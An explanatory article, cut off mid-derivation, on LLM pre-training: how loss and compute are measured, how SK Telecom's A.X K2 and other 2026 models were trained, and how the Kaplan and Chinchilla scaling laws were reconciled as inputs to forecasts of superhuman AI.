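# Pre-training, its scaling trends and forecasts of superhuman AI

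## What pre-training is and why forecasters use it

Pre-training is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data, mostly web pages, books and code. Later training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, reason and act. People who forecast when AI will surpass human ability have relied on pre-training since about 2020, because they can measure its inputs and because its results have tracked those inputs consistently.

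In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) claims that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large corpus. If that is right, a forecaster who can project progress in pre-training can also project much of the progress in AI overall.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that a half-trained model gives the true words these (invented) probabilities:

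| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it even odds, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The three losses add up to 9.21, an average of 3.07. The pre-training loss is this average taken over a large sample of text, and is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 21.5, which means the model did about as well as if it had faced 21 or 22 equally likely words each time.

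*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training steps. The parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, start at random values. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it, and software computes the loss. Backpropagation then calculates which way to move each parameter to make the true text more likely. The software adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle with new text.

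At the start of training, the model's predictions are useless. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and spreading the probability evenly across them gives a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8. If one round of adjustment raises the half-trained model's probability for "chocolate" from 0.01 to 0.02, the loss on that token drops from 4.61 to 3.91, the average loss drops to 2.84 and the perplexity drops to 17.1. Developers can train on trillions of tokens because the text itself supplies the correct next word, so nobody has to label anything.

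Pachocki calls such a predictor a "compressor", and Greene's account shows why. With base-2 logarithms, the loss equals the smallest average number of bits needed to store each token, given the model's predictions. The three words above would take 13.3 bits. To store a physics textbook in few bits, a model has to predict the next step of a derivation, which takes something like knowledge of physics. This is the intuition for why next-word prediction should produce general ability. It can't be used to predict which abilities will appear when, because the loss weights all tokens equally, so the same gain in log-probability counts as much on a comma as on the digit that finishes a calculation.

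Loss figures are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on the text used for measurement and on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on (Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens). If the tokeniser splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate" without changing the probability of the whole word, the total loss stays at 9.21 but is averaged over four tokens instead of three. The average falls to 2.30 and the perplexity from 21.5 to 10, though the model predicts the sentence exactly as well as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, counts this among the obvious problems with regulating or comparing labs by perplexity. Comparisons between models are safe only if they use the same text and either use the same tokeniser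 or correct for the difference.

### From data to a released product

Pre-training turns data that developers have collected, filtered and cut into tokens into a base model, which continues the text it is given. If asked a question, a base model may well reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the base model as having knowledge without behaviour.

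Post-training supplies the behaviour, usually in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, from which it picks up the shape that a reply should have. Preference tuning pushes it towards replies that a judge scores higher, the judge being either a person or a small model that predicts human taste. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things that models learn in this step. (This is the same Jared Kaplan who co-led the 2020 scaling work, now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

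RL can strengthen only attempts that the base model already makes. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was supposed to learn to use a search tool. Before any fine-tuning, its queries were malformed and every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and RL had nothing to strengthen. A base model that produces good attempts more often gives RL more to strengthen, which is one reason to expect gains in pre-training to carry through to the finished model.

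The last component is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and memory. According to Raschka, pre-training equips the model with knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. In practice, these contributions are hard to separate. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and followed them through the stages, because developers otherwise struggle to see how a choice at one stage affects the result. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI credits pre-training, RL and alignment work together. A benchmark score for a released product measures the whole pipeline, so nobody outside the lab can infer the base model's strength from it.

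The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also unclear. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage between the two, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-training* (2025) found that they use the term inconsistently. For one model family it meant adding multilingual data and long documents, for another a controlled shift in the mix of data, and for a third a new mix together with a shrinking learning rate (the size of each adjustment). A compute figure "for pre-training" may or may not include mid-training, so a forecaster comparing two such figures has to check what each one covers.

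### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The number of tokens it trains on, D, is the amount of data, and a token that the model reads twice counts twice. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that training takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one such operation. (FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second, and people confuse the two constantly.) A rule of thumb connects the three quantities:

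C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the result is added to a running sum. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter per token.

The backward pass, which finds the adjustments, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, explains why in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Each layer requires two calculations. One finds how the loss would change with the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it would change with the layer's inputs. That second result is used to calculate the adjustments for the layer below. Each calculation takes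 roughly as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and the total is 6. Making the adjustments adds almost no computation because it happens once per batch of tokens, and a batch held about half a million tokens in most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs.

The rule can be checked against a detailed count in *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models. *Estimation* counts the operations layer by layer for the original transformer, the 2017 network design from which today's language models descend, and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP for 7.5 billion tokens. That model has 213 million parameters, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high. The rule overestimates because about 62 million of the parameters are in tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the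 rule gives 6.8 × 10^18, within 3% of the detailed count. Kaplan and colleagues also left such tables out of N, because the scaling trends were cleaner without them.

The rule also errs in the other direction, because it omits the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones in its context. This computation grows with the length of the context. In Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, it adds a fraction n/12d to the forward pass, where n is the context length in tokens and d is the width of the network. That is about 5% for a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, and would be a third for 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,000. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, keeps the factor of 6 but adds a term for sequence length.

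Using the wrong value for N can cause a much bigger error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, the ones that any single token uses. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model has 35 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. If it were trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule would give 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with total parameters, almost 29 times as much. The higher figure would wrongly put the model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models posing "systemic risks".

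Counting conventions cause smaller discrepancies. Some sources count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves the figure. Some totals include post-training, while Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column.

### Why forecasters turned to pre-training

Forecasters can measure training compute in FLOP, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of data it was trained on, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. But such errors matter less than they seem to, because training compute has grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models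 has grown 5× a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. At that rate, an error of a factor of 3 equals eight months of growth.

A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues gave forecasters a reason to care about steady growth in inputs. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided that data was plentiful. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and even changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss. A forecaster could therefore set aside most details of design and focus on scale. Kaplan and colleagues added that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero, though they saw no sign of it yet.

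Policymakers use compute for much the same reason. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability, citing the link between training compute and benchmark scores, and the European threshold uses compute as that proxy.

### From inputs to a date

A forecast that starts from pre-training passes through four inferences, and it can go wrong at any of them.

1. From resources to training compute. Money buys chips, chips need power, and a run can last only so many months. Enough text has to exist as well. The forecaster assumes that all this keeps growing at some rate, or says when it stops.
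2. From training compute to loss. The answer depends on how developers split the compute between a larger model and more data. It also depends on algorithmic progress, since better methods and better data reach the same loss with fewer FLOP.
3. From loss to capability. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but people want to know whether a finished model can do a job, and post-training and the harness come in between.
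4. From capability to a date. Somebody has to fix what counts as superhuman and then find when the trend gets there.

Sceptics attack the third inference most directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's base models scored about the same from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. The finished models improved during that time through post-training and reasoning, so loss would have been a poor guide to what the products could do. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

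An example shows how errors at the other links change the forecast date. Its numbers are invented, apart from the 5× yearly growth in training compute. Suppose a forecaster decides that a capability needs 1,000 times the training compute of today's largest run. At 5× a year, that takes 4.3 years. If growth slows to 2.5× a year, it takes 7.5 years. If growth stays at 5× and better methods also make each FLOP go three times as far every year, the two rates multiply to 15× and it takes about two and a half years. If the requirement is really 10,000-fold, with 5× growth and no better methods, it takes 5.7 years. The tenfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by 1.4 years, while halving the yearly growth factor moves it by more than three.

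Forecasters can also skip links. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares "one-step" methods, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, with "two-step" methods, which first predict a general measure of ability and then the score. A one-step trend line doesn't require a theory of loss, but it works only if every skipped link keeps behaving as it did during the years used to fit the line. If the trend changes, the forecaster can't tell from the line which link changed.

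Whatever method they use, forecasters have to define what they mean by superhuman AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Looking at the same model and the same trend, a forecaster who meant "better than nearly all mathematicians at hard, well-posed problems" could reasonably say that superhuman AI has already arrived, while one who meant "better than people at every job" would say it hasn't.

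## How a pre-training run is carried out

A developer planning a run usually starts from the compute it can get and chooses a model to fit. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days in 2026. It estimated how many FLOP they could perform in that time and sized its model, A.X K2, accordingly, with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and about 8.2 trillion tokens of training text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the chips, duration, data and settings, so an outsider can follow the run from start to finish. Developers of larger models often disclose less. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about six times as much pre-training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the pre-training chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) omits the number of chips and the length of the run.

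### Collecting and filtering the text

SK Telecom started with about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text, twice what its chips could get through. Nearly two thirds of it was web pages: 9.1 trillion tokens in English, with an Nvidia dataset as the largest source, and 1.37 trillion in Korean from the company's own crawl. Software first has to extract the text from the raw files. This is harder for PDFs because columns, tables and captions get jumbled, so SK Telecom used a model that reads images of the pages. Deduplication then removes repeated documents, which would waste compute and make the model more likely to memorise them.

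The next step is to filter the documents for quality. SK Telecom had a large model score a sample for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and used it to rate the whole collection from 0 to 4. It set a separate minimum score for each topic and lowered it where rare knowledge might otherwise be lost. About 40% of the English web text was kept for the main stage of training, compared with 82% of the Korean, because there was less Korean text to spare.

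Developers filter some machine-written text out of their web data, but they also generate synthetic text to train on. DeepSeek removes auto-generated and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, the degradation that can follow when models train on the output of other models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rewriting good web pages, for example as questions and answers. This does less harm than scraping machine-written text from the web, probably because the rewriting starts from documents that have already been selected.

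The developer then sets the mixture of training data. The main training stage of A.X K2 used about 70% web text, 17% academic papers and 9% code, with small amounts of books and worked instructions. Any mixture favours some abilities over others. The start-up Magic, which wants to automate programming and AI research, gives low priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes testing its models on those subjects to see how much this choice reduces their performance.

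Developers also have to keep test material and training text apart, or the model can score well from memory. Magic removes from its tests any document that shares a 96-character stretch with its training data, as well as near-copies. Developers may suspect contamination without being able to prove it. For example, Magic noticed that an Nvidia model predicted specific numbers and phrases from medical documents remarkably well, even after another model had reworded them, and attributed this to memorisation. Developers can also test on questions newer than the training data. SK Telecom gives this reason for testing A.X K2 on programming problems from February to May 2025, but problems that old offer little protection for a 2026 model with freshly updated web and code data.

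### Cutting the text into tokens

Developers build the tokeniser before training and then keep it fixed. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A.X K2's vocabulary has 163,840 tokens and Trinity's has 200,000. A larger vocabulary turns the same text into fewer tokens but requires larger lookup tables.

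Small decisions in tokeniser design can affect a model's abilities. Trinity's tokeniser groups digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, because models do better at arithmetic when a three-digit token always stands for the same place value. Sirovatka and colleagues also tried merging tokens across word boundaries. This reduced the number of tokens in English text by 29%, but their trial models performed no better, so they dropped the idea.

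The main consequence for forecasters is that the amount of text in a token varies between tokenisers. A Korean passage takes a third more tokens with Trinity's tokeniser than with Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser. In English, Trinity's tokeniser differs from other recent ones by only a few per cent.

### The architecture

A.X K2 is a transformer, a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

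A.X K2 has 61 layers, 60 of which work this way. Each of the 60 has 256 experts, from which the router picks 8, and one shared expert that every token uses. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, about 44 million parameters. The parameter counts follow from this:

- All experts: 257 × 60 × 44 million = 679 billion parameters
- Experts that one token uses: 9 × 60 × 44 million = 24 billion parameters
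- Attention and everything else: about 9 billion, which every token uses

The model has 688 billion parameters in total, of which 33 billion are active for each token. It can store much more than a dense model with 33 billion parameters and uses about the same computation per token.

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) measured the benefit by training a dense model with 1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 7 billion, 1 billion of them active, on the same 4 trillion tokens. The mixture matched the dense model's final accuracy after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the data. This probably overstates the benefit, because the dense model was so small for its data that it would have learned little from the last few trillion tokens. Still, large developers have adopted this design and are using ever more experts. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes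 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a router that picks 16 out of 896 experts.

Designs also differ in how they compute attention. In the plain version, doubling the length of the text quadruples the work of comparing tokens with earlier ones. A.X K2 ends up with a version that needs less computation, in which each token draws on only 2,048 earlier positions, 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of neighbouring tokens before comparing them. In Trinity, three out of every four layers use only the previous few thousand tokens. These methods save the most computation when people use a model on long documents. They save less in pre-training, because most of it uses short stretches of text. More than 95% of A.X K2's data, for example, was processed 4,096 tokens at a time.

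### Trial runs

A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so developers choose the training recipe by testing small models and extrapolating. For each proposed change, Magic trains three models spanning a factor of 100 in compute, fits a power law to the results, and keeps the change if the fit suggests it will help at scale. Magic tests more than one size because many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones. Three points are not many for fitting a curve, so every few weeks Magic also trains a model at a tenth of full scale.

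SK Telecom used trial runs to choose a component called Gated Norm, which damps extreme values inside the network. Gated Norm lowered the loss on a 20-billion-parameter model, and adding another normalisation step did not lower it further. The company accepted a 5% slower run in return for stability.

The learning rate also has to carry over from small models to large ones. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the run wastes compute. For mixtures of experts, Tian and colleagues fitted a formula in 2025, which *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies to a small run:

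learning rate = 1.1576 × C^(−0.1529)

The formula gives 0.0011 for that run's 6 × 10^19 FLOP. A.X K2 took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, some 27,000 times as much, for which the formula gives 0.00023. SK Telecom, which relied on the same work by Tian and colleagues, used 0.00022.

Another approach, μ-parametrisation, rescales the starting values and step sizes as the network gets wider, so that the best learning rate hardly depends on the network's size. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best learning rate changed with width under the standard set-up but stayed nearly constant under μ-parametrisation.

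### The optimiser and the learning-rate schedule

The optimiser adjusts the parameters using the gradients from backpropagation, which are the slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. A.X K2 was trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and uses them to scale the step. DeepSeek and Arcee, the company behind Trinity, used a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of the network. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions can't dominate it. DeepSeek says it switched for faster convergence and more stable training.

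The learning rate changes during the run. SK Telecom raised it from zero over the first 25 billion tokens, held it at its peak for the rest of the main stage, and then lowered it in steps. The batch, the amount of text that the model processes between adjustments, grew too. It started at about 8 million tokens, to avoid sudden jumps in the gradient early on. After 295 billion tokens it reached 67 million, more than a hundred times the usual batch in Kaplan and colleagues' runs. Large batches let more chips work at once, because each chip can process part of the batch before the results are combined into one adjustment.

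### Splitting the work across chips

No single chip could hold A.X K2 during training. SK Telecom stored each parameter and its gradient in 4 bytes each, and each of the two running averages in 2 bytes. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 8.3 trillion bytes in all, which is about 46 times the memory of a B200, not counting intermediate results.

SK Telecom split the work in several ways at once. Pipeline parallelism divided the layers among eight groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the next. Expert parallelism spread the experts over the eight chips of each server, where connections are fastest. With data parallelism, groups of chips worked on different parts of the batch and combined their gradients before each update. For the long texts at the end of the run, the company also divided single documents among chips. Every division slows training, because chips wait for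 each other or for data to arrive.

The published figures are enough to work out the utilisation:

- Training compute (pre-training only): 6 × 33 billion × 8.2 trillion = 1.62 × 10^24 FLOP
- Chip time: 512 chips × 70 days × 86,400 seconds = 3.10 × 10^9 chip-seconds
- Speed achieved: 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip

A B200 has a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit number format that SK Telecom used for most of the arithmetic, so utilisation was about 12%. Measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half as high, it would be 23%. These figures don't count the arithmetic that SK Telecom repeated to save memory. It discarded the intermediate results of the forward pass and computed them again during the backward pass, which raised the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. This made the run faster overall because the freed memory let each chip process more text at a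 time. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 31% on Nvidia's older A100 chips, but that is a sustained peak, whereas SK Telecom's 12% is an average over the whole 70 days, including any time the chips were idle.

The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's running averages, so that a crash means losing hours of work instead of weeks. SK Telecom also used checkpoints to produce the A.X K2 base model. It averaged the parameters of the last six, giving more weight to the later ones, and found the result consistently better than any one of them.

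### Mid-training

Towards the end of a run, developers change the diet. They bring in their best data as the learning rate falls, and then lengthen the context. A.X K2 went through these stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Context length | Learning rate | Web text | Instructions, reasoning and agent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 trillion | 4,096 | rises to 0.00022, then constant | 70% | 3% |
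| 2 | 1.4 trillion | 4,096 | falls to 0.00007 | 26% | 26% |
| 3A | 0.22 trillion | 32,000 | rises to 0.00007, falls to 0.000022 | 12% | 52% |
| 3B and 3C | 0.14 trillion | 128,000 | rises to 0.000022, then constant | 10% | 57% |

Many developers call Stages 2 and 3 mid-training, but SK Telecom counts them as pre-training. Good data is scarce, and SK Telecom wanted the model to finish training on the hardest and most valuable material, while the adjustments were getting smaller. It used only the first 6.4 trillion of the roughly 8 trillion tokens it had planned for Stage 1, but ran the later stages in full.

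Training on long contexts comes last because it takes more compute. Developers disagree on how to increase the context length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that a longer stage at 32,000 tokens barely improved results on long documents, so most of that budget was moved to training at 256,000. Sirovatka and colleagues saw no benefit in increasing the length gradually and went straight to 256,000.

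By the end of its pre-training run, A.X K2 was training mostly on worked instructions, chains of reasoning and records of agents using tools. Pre-training data is no longer just web text, and a base model's score on a reasoning test now partly reflects this late material. Forecasters who compare base models from 2020 and 2026 are therefore comparing different kinds of training as well as different amounts.

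The late stages make up 22% of A.X K2's tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project in which a second phase, with more mathematics and code, used 4.2 trillion of 10.5 trillion tokens, or 40%. In these cases, a compute estimate that left out mid-training would be about 20% to 40% too low, which is small compared with the other errors in such estimates.

### How runs fail

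The most visible failure is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may fade by itself or ruin the run. DeepSeek met repeated spikes while training its V4 models. Engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but DeepSeek found that the spikes returned. It traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two remedies. The first caps the values. The second chooses each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network don't change at the same time. The second remedy slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

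*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, using a version of the Muon optimizer with an added safeguard for attention.

A training recipe that works on small models can fail on a larger one, as happened with Trinity Large. Arcee and its partners had already trained models of 6 and 26 billion parameters. When they trained Trinity Large, which has 400 billion, the loss at first fell as expected. Then the router began sending more tokens to some experts, others fell out of use, and the loss and test scores stopped improving. The warning sign was the overload on the busiest expert, which is its load above the average, divided by the average. If the average expert receives 100 tokens and the busiest 250, the overload is 1.5. In the failing runs, the overload stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply.

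Lowering the learning rate and other single changes only delayed the collapse. With little time left on the chips, the team made six changes at once, including a gentler rule for balancing the experts, 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, and six ordinary dense layers at the start instead of three. A bug initially disabled another of the changes, a penalty on extreme outputs, so the team had to add it mid-run at a hundredth of the planned strength. The final run processed 17 trillion tokens without a spike, but nobody knows which of the changes prevented another collapse. Magic's first attempts to scale up a small dense model in late 2024 also repeatedly became unstable, in different ways.

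Hardware can also disrupt a training run. Trinity Large was trained on 2,048 brand-new B300 chips, which failed intermittently until firmware updates reduced the faults. The team kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes. Some versions of the training software also ran slower on these chips, so the engineers had to search through the releases for one that worked well.

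Other faults only make the loss noisier. In Trinity's run, long documents filled consecutive batches, so the model kept adjusting to one subject and then another. Before the last phase, the team started drawing text at random from a large pool of open documents. The step-to-step variation in loss fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data mixture changed at the same time.

The usual formula for training compute counts only the tokens of the successful run. Failed attempts also use chips, so the formula understates the total compute a developer used to produce the model.

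### What closed laboratories withhold

OpenAI published the size and token count of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. For their leading models, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now generally withhold the total and active parameter counts, token count, data mixture, number of chips, length of the run, utilisation and loss curve, so forecasters have to estimate them. Magic points out that the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not openly available, so outsiders can't measure the loss themselves either.

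A.X K2 gives an idea of how far off outside estimates of training compute might be. If SK Telecom had disclosed only that it trained the model on 512 B200 chips for 70 days, an outsider might have assumed 31% utilisation, as in EngGPT2's run. Using the B200's 8-bit peak, they would have estimated 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.7 times the real figure. Using the 16-bit peak, they would have estimated 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third too high.

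## Choosing the model size and the amount of data

Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model sees fewer tokens. SK Telecom trained a model with 33 billion active parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens. The same compute could have trained a model with 330 billion active parameters on 0.82 trillion tokens, or one with 3.3 billion on 82 trillion. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to use all that text, and one that is too large trains on too little text to learn what it could. The compute-optimal split lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss. Forecasters need it to predict the loss from a projected amount of compute, and to work out how much text the run would use.

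### Two rival scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into model size. In their fits, the best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much data. Developers followed this approach. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on 300 billion tokens each, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

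Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
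- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. The loss was high for very small and very large models, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size.
- They fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs.

These methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how model size should grow with compute, which means that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

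By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute. Hoffmann's team therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher's training had. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and needed about a quarter as much compute to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the industry's rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only these two models at full scale.

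### Why they disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and the 2020 study's to the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 study had lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens regardless of a run's planned length, so a model evaluated after a few billion tokens had barely begun the fine adjustments that reduce the loss at the end. Two later studies tested this plausible explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap.

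Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs, on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result (in its raw form, an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size). Then they corrected one suspected fault after another. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size moved like this:

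| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which changed the slope of the trend. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the 2020 set-up. Small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it, so they seemed to need a lot of data, and the data requirement seemed to grow slowly as models got larger.

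Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attributed the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They applied the Chinchilla formula without the embedding parameters (the lookup tables for tokens) and only to the small model sizes studied in 2020. This produced an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to that of the 2020 law.

The wrong law fitted the data very well, which should make forecasters uneasy. When Porian and colleagues reproduced it, the straight line explained 99.8% to 99.9% of the variation in the best model size. The error was systematic, so it changed the line's slope but added almost no scatter.

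### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to all their runs predicts the loss itself:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. D includes only fresh text, and repeated text needs separate scaling laws.

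Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. The constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original data was not public, so Besiroglu's team read 240 of the runs off a chart, taking size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They then refitted the formula and found two faults. The original fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset in the study.

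The early stop also explains why the original paper's error bars were so narrow. The paper reported one exponent as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 runs. The original authors confirmed the software fault.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

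The refit is also uncertain, since the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate. Even so, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method in several ways and confirmed its guidance on how to split compute.

With the refitted constants, the formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, so it was short of data. Chinchilla was smaller, which raised the size penalty by 0.031 to 0.081, but it was trained on more text, which lowered the data penalty by 0.057 to 0.075.

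### Deriving the optimum

To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N), so that only N is left to choose:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the size penalty and raises the data penalty. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which means where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

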